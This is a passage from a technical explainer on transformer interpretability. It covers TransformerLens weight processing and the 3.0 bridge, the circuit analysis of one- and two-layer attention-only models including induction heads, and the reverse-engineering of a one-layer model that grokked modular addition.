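x₂ = x₁ / √mean(x₁²)
x₃ = x₂ × w, coordinate by coordinate
x₄ = x₃ + b

The learned parts are the scale w and the bias b. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out here.) In a GPT-2-style model, every LayerNorm feeds straight into a matrix multiplication with some matrix W and bias B. Substituting the last two steps gives

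x₄W + B = x₂(diag(w)W) + (bW + B)

where diag(w) is the matrix with w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The library therefore multiplies each row of W by the matching entry of w, adds bW to the old bias, and discards w and b. The result is the same for every input, apart from rounding, so the output probabilities are the same too.

Suppose LayerNorm scales two coordinates by 2 and 0.5, and an MLP neuron has weights of 3 and 4 on them. Folding multiplies the weights by these scales, giving 6 and 2. The neuron therefore depends three times as much on the first coordinate as on the second, even though its raw weight on the second is larger.

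The library can also simplify the folded matrix. It takes the weights that lead into each output and subtracts their mean, so that they average zero. This leaves the output unchanged because the coordinates of x₂ add up to zero.

A similar argument applies to everything that writes to the residual stream, namely the two embedding tables, the attention output matrices, the second matrix of each MLP and their biases. Every part that reads from the stream does so through a LayerNorm, which begins by subtracting the mean. If some part adds the same number c to every coordinate, the mean rises by c and the subtraction removes it:

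LayerNorm(x + c·(1, 1, …, 1)) = LayerNorm(x)

In a model of width 3, a head that writes (6, 5, 4) thus has exactly the same effect as one that writes (1, 0, −1). The library subtracts the mean from each vector that a matrix can write, which turns the first vector into the second. The benefit is modest: a head no longer looks important because of a large component that has no effect. The only comment in the notes on why removing the dimension is useful is "I have no idea!" The argument fails for RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, and the reference page TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* advises against centring the folded matrices of models that use it.

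Centring the output matrix does change the logits, but by the same amount for every token. Softmax ignores such a shift, because the factor eᶜ appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

eˡⁱ⁺ᶜ / Σⱼ eˡʲ⁺ᶜ = eˡⁱ / Σⱼ eˡʲ

Here lᵢ is the logit of token i. For each dimension of the residual stream, the library subtracts the average output weight over the vocabulary from each token's weight. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens and a head added 7, 5 and 6 to their logits, it now adds 1, −1 and 0. The differences between the tokens are unchanged. The subtraction only removes the 6 that the head added to every logit, which had no effect on the tokens' probabilities.

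Last, the library removes the constant that a GPT-2 head adds to its values. Attention weights add up to one, so this constant is unchanged when the values are averaged, whatever the attention pattern. The library multiplies it by the head's output matrix and adds the result to the bias of the whole attention layer. The head's remaining output then depends on its input.

After these steps, researchers can split a logit into contributions:

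logit of token t = (1/σ) × Σ (vector written by each part · output vector of t) + constant

The sum runs over the embeddings, heads and MLPs, and σ is the standard deviation of the final residual stream. This technique, direct logit attribution, would give misleading numbers if the final LayerNorm's scale had not been folded into the output matrix.

Division by σ is the part of LayerNorm that rewriting can't remove, because it isn't linear. Doubling the residual stream also doubles σ, so the result stays the same. The project's notes recommend treating σ as a constant for most questions, since it is the same for the whole stream at a given position. This is risky when the parts being studied make up much of the stream, because removing them changes σ, which rescales every other contribution. Some researchers avoid the problem by training models without LayerNorm.

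If a model shares one embedding table between input and output, its processed weights are suitable for analysis but not for further training. Processing changes the input and output tables differently, so they no longer match, and further training would treat them as two separate tables.

### Version 3.0 and custom models

HookedTransformer is a separate implementation, so developers had to rewrite each new kind of model inside the library, and any mistake could become a hidden bug. On 17 April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new class, TransformerBridge, which instead keeps a model's original code from Hugging Face, the company whose software and website most open models use. An adapter for each architecture maps the model's parts to the library's hook points. At its release, the bridge covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

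HookedTransformer is deprecated but will work throughout the 3.x versions. Larson, the library's main maintainer, intends to remove it in the next major version. The old hook names also still work, although new ones such as `blocks.0.hook_in` are preferred.

TransformerLens used to process weights by default when loading a pretrained model. The bridge leaves them as they are unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, so old analysis code may run without errors but give different numbers. Direct logit attribution and the sizes of residual-stream vectors change, but the loss and the most likely token stay the same, so checking those two won't reveal the difference. The change matters less to people who train their own models, because a HookedTransformer built from a configuration always started with unprocessed weights.

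Larson's announcement and the TransformerLens migration guide deal with models from Hugging Face, which could give the impression that the new version has no place for a model trained from scratch. It does. The reference page TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* documents a method called `boot_native`, which builds a small model with random weights and needs nothing from Hugging Face:

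```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_native(dict(
    n_layers=2, n_heads=4, d_model=128, d_head=32,
    d_vocab=28, n_ctx=64, attn_only=True,
    normalization_type="LN", seed=0))
```

The result has the same caching and hook functions as any other bridge. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.native.model* module supports attention-only models, LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and learned or rotary position embeddings, but not models without normalisation. The attention code returns the attention pattern together with its finished output, which suggests that a hook on the pattern can read it but runs too late to change the output. Anyone who plans to edit attention patterns should first check that an edit has an effect.

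Someone whose model has an unusual design can keep their own PyTorch code and write an adapter for it. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how to register the adapter without changing the library. Writing an adapter takes more work than copying weights, but it lets them study the same model they trained.

Existing projects can also stay with HookedTransformer and pin their TransformerLens version. Pinning matters because HookedTransformer's acceptance tests are suspended, and TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that changes to the class's internals now go in "essentially untested" at that level.

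Whichever class researchers choose, the library by default adds a start token to the front of text input, even for models trained without one. For a nanoGPT Shakespeare model, this would shift every character by one position, so the setting `prepend_bos` should be off. Passing token numbers instead of text also avoids the issue.

The main alternative is nnsight, a library that gives access to the activations of an existing PyTorch model under the names in the model's own code. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* provides code for loading its altered GPT-2 in either library. With nnsight, a nanoGPT model needs no conversion, but its query, key and value matrices stay fused, and the researcher has to slice them by head.

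## Attention-only models with one and two layers

Setting `attn_only=True` in TransformerLens builds a decoder-only transformer without MLPs, the kind of model that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed in 2021. They trained models with zero, one and two layers on ordinary text and tried to explain the models' predictions from their weights.

Most of these models have 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer, so they are as wide as GPT-2 small, at 768 dimensions. The vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, so with at most two attention layers, most of the parameters are in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Unlike GPT-2, these models add a position vector just before the query and key matrices, not to the residual stream. Position can therefore affect where a head attends, but the head can't copy the position vector.

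### From a product to a sum

Apart from LayerNorm, the attention weights are the only nonlinear part of an attention-only model. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses those patterns as fixed numbers, so the rest of the computation is matrix multiplication.

Write tᵢ for the token at position i, as a list of 50,000 zeros with a single one at that token's place. W_E is the embedding matrix, W_U the output matrix, and A^h_ij the attention that head h pays from position i to position j. (The matrices here multiply vectors from the left, the reverse of the order in TransformerLens.) A one-layer model then computes

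logitsᵢ = W_U (W_E tᵢ + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_O^h W_V^h W_E tⱼ)

and multiplying out the bracket gives

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) tⱼ

where W_OV is short for W_O W_V. This step is path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term for each route from an input token to the logits. One route goes straight down the residual stream, and each head provides another.

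An MLP would prevent this because its nonlinearity doesn't distribute over addition. GELU(1) + GELU(−1) is about 0.68, while GELU(1 − 1) is 0, so there is no general way to divide an MLP's output among the heads that contributed to its input.

The trained models have LayerNorm, which the equations leave out. Elhage and colleagues fold its fixed parts into the neighbouring weights, much as TransformerLens does, and treat the remaining division as a rescaling of the paths that pass through it. This makes it hard to compare the importance of paths through different layers.

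### Zero layers: a table of token pairs

A model with no layers has only the direct route:

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ

A transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is reproduce bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows any given token. The product of its unembedding and embedding matrices, W_U W_E, is a table of 2.5 billion entries, one for each pair of tokens. This table can only approximate the true statistics, because the model represents each token with only 768 dimensions.

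The same term appears in every larger transformer, but there it doesn't have to represent all the bigram statistics, because other parts of the model predict some of them. According to Elhage and colleagues, it often represents bigrams that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### One layer: two tables per head

With the embedding and output matrices included, each head becomes a pair of tables whose rows and columns are tokens:

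QK circuit: W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K
OV circuit: W_U W_OV^h W_E

An entry of the QK circuit is the attention score between a current token and an earlier one, before the usual scaling and without the effect of position. An entry of the OV circuit is the amount by which attending to an earlier token would raise or lower the logit of a possible next token. Researchers still divide heads this way in much larger models. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), who built a tool for visualising attention heads in large language models, say that one reason heads are harder to display than neurons is that each head combines two circuits.

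Reading the two tables together gives patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams:

[earlier token] … [current token] → [next token]

In one skip-trigram, "keep … in" raises the probability of "mind". Schoeninger (2023), in notes for a reading group, gives some examples from Python code. In one of them, `open` followed later by a comma raises the probability of `r`, `w`, `rb` and `wb`, the codes for reading or writing a file. Some skip-trigrams make sense only with outside knowledge. For example, "Israel … K" raises the probability of "nes" because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

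Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. Their OV circuits raise the logit of whatever token they attend to, and their QK circuits restrict attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some heads can copy words that are tokenized differently with and without a leading space. For example, " Ralph" is a single token, but "Ralph" splits into "R" and "alph". These heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

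### An eigenvalue test for copying

Nobody can read 2.5 billion entries per table, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a number that would show whether a head copies. They used eigenvalues. If M is the OV circuit and v is a weighted mix of tokens for which

M v = λ v

with λ positive, then attending to that mix raises the logits of the same mix. The mix might be a set of plural nouns, for instance, that all make one another more likely. A table that copied every token equally would be a positive multiple of the identity matrix, with only positive eigenvalues. Random weights give about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy to a significant degree, which agrees with what the researchers saw when they inspected the largest entries.

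The calculation is cheap because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Moving one factor from the end of the product to the front shrinks a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix to 64 × 64. In TransformerLens, for head `h` of layer `l`:

```python
left = model.W_O[l, h] @ model.W_U       # d_head rows, one column per token
right = model.W_E @ model.W_V[l, h]      # one row per token, d_head columns
eig = torch.linalg.eigvals(left @ right)
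score = (eig.sum() / eig.abs().sum()).real
```

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for random weights.

The test isn't conclusive. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an OV circuit could be

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | 3 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect score, yet attending to token 1 makes token 1 less likely. Positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average, because a matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is a token's effect on itself.

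### Errors that the factoring forces

A head's OV circuit doesn't depend on the current token. Whatever "keep" contributes when the current token is "in", it also contributes, in the same proportions, when the current token is "at". Suppose a head helps with both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", and attending fully to "keep" adds 5 to the logit of "mind" and 4 to that of "bay". With invented attention weights, the head's contributions are:

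| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| at | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The head therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", and after "at" it favours the wrong word. The direct path can correct some of this, since it encodes which words tend to follow "at", and a second head could handle one of the phrases. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights. They describe the tradeoff as probably good for the model overall, but didn't measure how much the errors increase the loss. The finding is interesting because researchers can identify a mistake and its cause from the weights before seeing the model make it.

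The skip-trigram tables are still an incomplete description because skip-trigrams compete for attention. If "keep" has a score of 4 and 20 other tokens have scores of 0, the softmax gives "keep" a weight of 0.73. Adding one token with a score of 6 cuts that to 0.11. This dependence lets a one-layer model do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can, though the paper mentions it only in a footnote.

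A sum of skip-trigrams can't solve a task in which each text contains "forward" or "reverse", then "up" or "down", then an equals sign. The answer is the stated direction after "forward" and the opposite direction after "reverse". Each of the four words adds a fixed amount to the logit of "up" minus the logit of "down". The total has to be positive for "forward up" and "reverse down" and negative for "forward down" and "reverse up". But each pair of texts contains all four words once, so the two totals in each pair add up to the same number, which can't be both positive and negative.

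Two attention heads can solve the problem. One attends to "reverse" when it is present and writes nothing; otherwise, it copies the direction. The other attends to "forward" when it is present and writes nothing; otherwise, it writes the opposite direction. In both heads, attending to one word switches off the response to another, which someone reading single table entries would miss.

Elhage and colleagues say they understand the one-layer model the way someone understands a giant linear regression or a large database. In their view, no algorithmic mystery remains, but the model contains too much for anyone to hold in their head. The competition for attention makes the claim that no mystery remains a little too strong.

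### Two layers: heads that use other heads' output

In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can use the output of a first-layer head. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds. Q-composition and K-composition use the earlier head's output to compute the later head's queries and keys, respectively, which changes where the later head attends. V-composition uses it to compute the values, which changes what information the later head moves.

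Only V-composition adds new paths to the logits. With the attention patterns fixed, the expansion has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 12 × 12 = 144 paths through two heads. Each two-head path behaves like an extra attention head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head, with the pattern A^h₂ A^h₁ and the matrix W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token together move information two positions forward.

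Q-composition and K-composition act through the attention patterns, so they don't appear in that sum. To see them, the researchers expanded the second layer's attention scores in the same way. In the two-layer model they studied, this led them to induction heads, which continue sequences that occurred earlier in the text.

Suppose token A is at position 5, B is at position 6, and A occurs again at position 20. The model should predict B.

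1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 6 it reads A and adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. Ignoring the other heads, the stream there is now W_E B + W_OV^p W_E A, where p stands for the previous-token head.

2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at position 20 from the current token, A, and compares it with the key at position 6. The score is

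   (W_E A)ᵀ W_QK (W_E B) + (W_E A)ᵀ W_QK W_OV^p (W_E A)

The term containing B compares two tokens that may be unrelated. The term with A on both sides is large if the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^p W_E has large diagonal entries, meaning it matches each token with itself.

3. The head therefore attends to position 6, where the *preceding* token equals the current one. It doesn't attend to position 5, because the copy added there is of whatever came before A.

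4. The head's OV circuit is a copying table. It reads B from position 6 and raises the logit of B.

If A hasn't occurred before, the head attends to the start token and adds almost nothing.

A one-layer model can't do this, because its key at position 6 is made from B alone and contains no information about the A before it. It can copy B only if it learned in training that B often follows A. Quanta Magazine illustrates the difference with the made-up name "Gigamuru" after the word "Doctor". The name never appeared in training, so a one-layer model has no stored association to use, but a two-layer model can find the word that followed "Doctor" earlier in the text. Using earlier text this way to improve later predictions is a form of in-context learning.

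GPT-2-style models have another way to build an induction head, because their position vectors are in the residual stream. A first-layer head at position 20 can attend to the earlier A at position 5 and copy its position. The second-layer head can then use that position in its query to attend to position 6. This is Q-composition, and it needs no previous-token head. It therefore makes sense to check a nanoGPT model for both versions.

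### Evidence for the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues first saw the pattern on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursley" recurs in several pieces. Such text is weak evidence, since a head might have learned which pieces of names go together. So they also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The ordinary statistics of language don't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the token that followed the previous copy of the current token.

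The test is easy to repeat on any model:

```python
L = 50
half = torch.randint(model.cfg.d_vocab, (8, L))
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(torch.cat([half, half], dim=1))
stripe = cache["pattern", 1].diagonal(-(L - 1), dim1=-2, dim2=-1)
print(stripe[..., 1:].mean((0, 2)))      # one number per second-layer head
```

With 50 random tokens repeated once, an induction head should always attend 49 positions back. The code prints each head's average attention to that position, which is close to 1 for a clean induction head. A high value shows what the head does on repeated text but not how it finds the position.

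To show how, the researchers measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. For K-composition, the measure is

‖W_QK^h₂ W_OV^h₁‖ / (‖W_QK^h₂‖ ‖W_OV^h₁‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The original diagram showed a single first-layer head, the previous-token head, feeding the keys of several induction heads, and no other composition worth mentioning.

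The original diagram of composition between heads was wrong because the software used to compute it reordered the factors in the matrix product to save time. Reordering preserves the eigenvalues but not the norm that the diagram was based on. By luck, the incorrect value was large for the kind of composition that induction heads use and small for other kinds. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it shows more composition overall. Two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

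The eigenvalue test separately supports this mechanism, which requires a copying OV circuit and a QK term that matches tokens with themselves. Both matrices should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads were at the extreme positive end for both. Elhage and colleagues had picked these heads for their large K-composition, but they argued that the test wasn't circular because a large matrix product can just as well have negative eigenvalues.

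### Removing paths by length

The researchers also wanted to know whether they could ignore the 144 virtual heads. Each looked unimportant, but together they might matter. No activation in the model corresponds to a virtual head, so ordinary ablation can't remove it. They used a sequence of runs instead:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. The loss now reflects the direct path alone.
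3. Run it a third time with the same patterns. Compute and save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. Those saved outputs came from heads that saw only the token embeddings, so the loss now reflects the direct path and all the single-head paths.

For a two-layer model, the normal run already includes the two-head paths. The drop in loss from one stage to the next is the contribution of the longer paths that the later stage adds. The two-head paths, called virtual heads, made only a small difference in this model. Among the single-head paths, those through the second layer mattered most.

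The first layer still matters, because every run uses the original attention patterns, and the induction heads' patterns already depend on the previous-token head. The experiment rules out a large role for V-composition but doesn't test Q-composition or K-composition.

### How complete the explanation is

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests the simple account more rigorously on another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. The test replaces inputs to the induction heads that are irrelevant under a given hypothesis with their values from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, this should not make the model's predictions worse.

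The test used texts that end in tokens after which induction tends to help. The loss was normally 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received all their input from an unrelated text. The score of a hypothesis is the share of this 0.053 gap that the model recovers when the heads receive only the inputs that are relevant under the hypothesis.

| Relevant inputs to the induction heads | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
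|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account: current token for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from the unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also treats three first-layer heads as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

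The simple account recovers only about a third of the induction heads' benefit. Much of the shortfall comes from the queries. Some first-layer heads attend mainly to copies of the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads appear to rely on this changed representation. Using three tokens instead of one also lets a head attend more to places where a longer stretch of text matches.

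The four-step derivation therefore explains the core of the mechanism but not everything a trained induction head does, even in a model with two layers and no MLPs. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues, who had called their version the minimal way to build an induction head and had noted that other models match further back.

### The missing MLPs

Elhage and colleagues call the absence of MLPs a major weakness of their work. MLPs hold two-thirds of a normal model's weights, and they write that their framework can probably explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLPs. However, they did find induction heads in large models, which suggests that some circuits in those models consist mainly of attention.

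Path expansion still helps at the edges of an MLP. In a one-layer model with an MLP after the attention heads, the input to the neurons is

W_in W_E tᵢ + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_in W_OV^h W_E) tⱼ

so a researcher can read off how much each token excites each neuron, directly or through a given head. On the other side, W_U W_out gives each neuron's effect on the logits. What these tables don't supply is a meaning for the neuron in between. In deeper models the problem grows, because one MLP's output becomes part of the next one's input. The researchers found most neurons hard to form any hypothesis about. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through a model, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

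*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* suggests that superposition may be why MLP layers are hard to interpret, and much of the later work on MLPs started from that idea. Chris Olah, who led the project, later added a summary to the paper that covers follow-up research up to February 2023. It lists *Toy Models of Superposition*, evidence from another group that typical neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, and a model that Anthropic designed to have less superposition, in which some neurons seemed interpretable. Other researchers kept the ordinary MLP but simplified the task, for example by training a one-layer transformer only to add numbers modulo a prime.

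## Modular addition: a one-layer model reverse-engineered

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. Adding 20 to 100 gives 120, which is one full lap plus 7, so the answer is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task alone and worked out how it computes its answers, including the MLP's part in the computation.

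The input has three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and the model predicts the sum at the equals sign. It has four attention heads of 32 dimensions, a width of 128 and 512 MLP neurons, for a total of about 226,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues left out LayerNorm, learned separate input and output tables, and replaced GELU with the simpler ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and keeps positive ones. In TransformerLens, the configuration would be:

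```python
cfg = HookedTransformerConfig(
    n_layers=1, n_heads=4, d_model=128, d_head=32, d_mlp=512,
    d_vocab=114, d_vocab_out=113, n_ctx=3,     # token 113 is "="
    act_fn="relu", normalization_type=None)
```

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the model on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs and tested it on the rest. They set weight decay to 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step, so weights that don't help lower the loss move toward zero.

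The model soon answered every training question correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%. This is an example of grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite abruptly, learns to handle new ones. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022.

### Addition as rotation

The model places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The number a then sits at the angle wa, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Adding 113 to a adds exactly k full turns, so the wrap-around takes care of itself. The algorithm has three steps:

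1. The embedding table supplies cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb.
2. Attention and the MLP multiply these in pairs and combine the products:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c the score

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a+b)) · sin wc

The last step does not need to multiply activations together again, because cos wc and sin wc are fixed weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

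Take 100 + 20 at frequency 14, where each unit is 14/113 of a turn. After dropping full turns, 100 lies at 140.2° and 20 at 172.0°. Step 2 gives

cos(w·120) ≈ (−0.77)(−0.99) − (0.64)(0.14) ≈ 0.67
sin(w·120) ≈ (0.64)(−0.99) + (−0.77)(0.14) ≈ −0.74

This is the point at 312.2°, which is also where 7 lies, so 7 scores 1. But 15 scores 0.998, because it is eight units further on, and eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to 112/113, almost a full turn. The two scores are so close that the model would need enormous weights to give the right answer a high probability, and weight decay discourages large weights.

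Other frequencies separate the two candidates. The trained model uses five:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

With equal weights on the five frequencies, no wrong answer scores higher than 2.59.

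In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. Each frequency likewise narrows the answer to a set of nearly tied candidates, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. They prove that when frequencies are chosen at random, having a number of them proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the right answer a comfortable margin. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically.

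### Where the products come from

A weight matrix can only add up its inputs, so the products in step 2 need a nonlinear part of the model. Attention is one candidate, since it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input. The equals sign pays almost no attention to itself, so each head divides its attention between a and b. Nanda and colleagues found that the share A that goes to a closely follows

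A ≈ 0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb)

To see how this produces a product, suppose that β is zero and that the head copies the cosine of whatever it attends to. Its output is then

A cos wa + (1 − A) cos wb = ½(cos wa + cos wb) + α(cos wa − cos wb)²

and multiplying out the square gives a term in cos wa · cos wb.

Two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns and nearly identical value and output matrices, so their products cancel. Together they only strengthen the plain sines and cosines in the residual stream. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the MLP.

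### Four lines of evidence

The first line of evidence is periodicity. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to each dimension of the embedding table, which in TransformerLens takes one line:

```python
torch.fft.rfft(model.W_E[:113], dim=0).norm(dim=1)   # size of each frequency, 0 to 56
```

Only six of the 56 frequencies in the trained embedding table had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the model use five of those six. In an untrained table, all 56 would have similar sizes. The attention patterns, neurons and logits are also periodic.

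This test depends on listing the numbers in the right order. An earlier study had found no sparse set of frequencies in transformers that multiply modulo a prime. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the choice of basis. Multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents when each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Running the transform on the numbers in their usual order could therefore miss a simple mechanism.

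The second line of evidence is that ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, account for nearly all of the combined map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the map's norm. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A weighted sum of the five scores from step 3 explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

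Third, most individual neurons fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Neurons that respond to one frequency also affect the logits only at that frequency.

The fourth line of evidence is ablation. For each candidate answer, the logits for all 12,769 questions form a 113 × 113 table. Nanda and colleagues applied the Fourier transform along both axes of the table, set chosen components to zero and transformed the result back. This removes a pattern from the model's output, regardless of which heads or neurons produced it. They also ablated parts of the MLP's activations.

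| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the terms in w(a+b) in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the model does worse than chance. This row is the most convincing, because the improvements in the other rows are large as percentages but change a loss that was already almost zero. Nanda and colleagues ignore the connection that carries the residual stream past the MLP, although removing it nearly quadruples the loss. This is reasonable because accuracy stays at 100%, but by the same standard the improvements should also be given little weight.

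The formulas are also only approximate inside the network. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, re-examined the published model, which answers all 12,769 questions correctly. They varied the position of one input continuously around its usual place on the circle. Exact multiplication of points on the circle as complex numbers would turn a tiny circle of inputs into a tiny circle of outputs. The trained layers turned it into an ellipse, typically about twice as long as it was wide, and at frequency 42 they also flipped it over at 21% of the points tested. These in-between inputs never occur in the task, so the results don't contradict the algorithm, but they mean the model has learned a method that works for the task's 113 numbers rather than a general way to multiply.

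### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the model saved earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed from the logits. It stays low while the model relies on memorised answers and rises as the model starts to depend on the algorithm.

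- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss both fall, so the model is learning the training answers without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall. The weights shrink, but the ordinary training and test losses hardly change.
- **Clean-up (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply. The embedding table concentrates further on a few frequencies.

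On this account, the model learns the general algorithm gradually, but remaining memorisation causes errors on unseen inputs. The algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours the algorithm and eventually removes the memorised answers.

The boundaries between the phases are not sharp. Fuentes and colleagues report that test accuracy had already reached 51% at epoch 9,400, the nominal start of the clean-up. They also found that the key frequencies' share of the variation in the logits rose from 10% at epoch 5,400 to 90% at epoch 11,400, well into the clean-up. During the clean-up, though, this share would have risen even if the circuit had stopped improving, because the memorised part was shrinking.

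Four more runs with other random seeds went through the same phases. All finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they grokked at different times, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when a run will grok.

Grokking never happened without some form of regularisation, which discourages overfitting. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Grokking also depended on the amount of training data. The model generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, but had not generalised after 40,000 epochs when trained on 10 or 20%.

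He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. They also divide grokking into three stages, but theirs are one of memorisation and two of generalisation. Their analysis suggests that different runs settle on different frequencies largely because their random initial weights differ. Frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the winner is usually the one that starts out strongest and has its input and output weights best aligned. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread phases, so much of the noise cancels when the network adds their signals.

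### Clock or Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *The Clock and the Pizza* that not every network that learns modular addition uses the algorithm Nanda and colleagues found. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. With ordinary attention, a typical model seemed to use that algorithm, which they named the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that every position got the same weight, the model still learned the task, but its logits followed a different formula. They called this second algorithm the Pizza.

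Fixed attention can't multiply. It can only add the two points on the circle, which amounts to finding their midpoint. Its horizontal coordinate is

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

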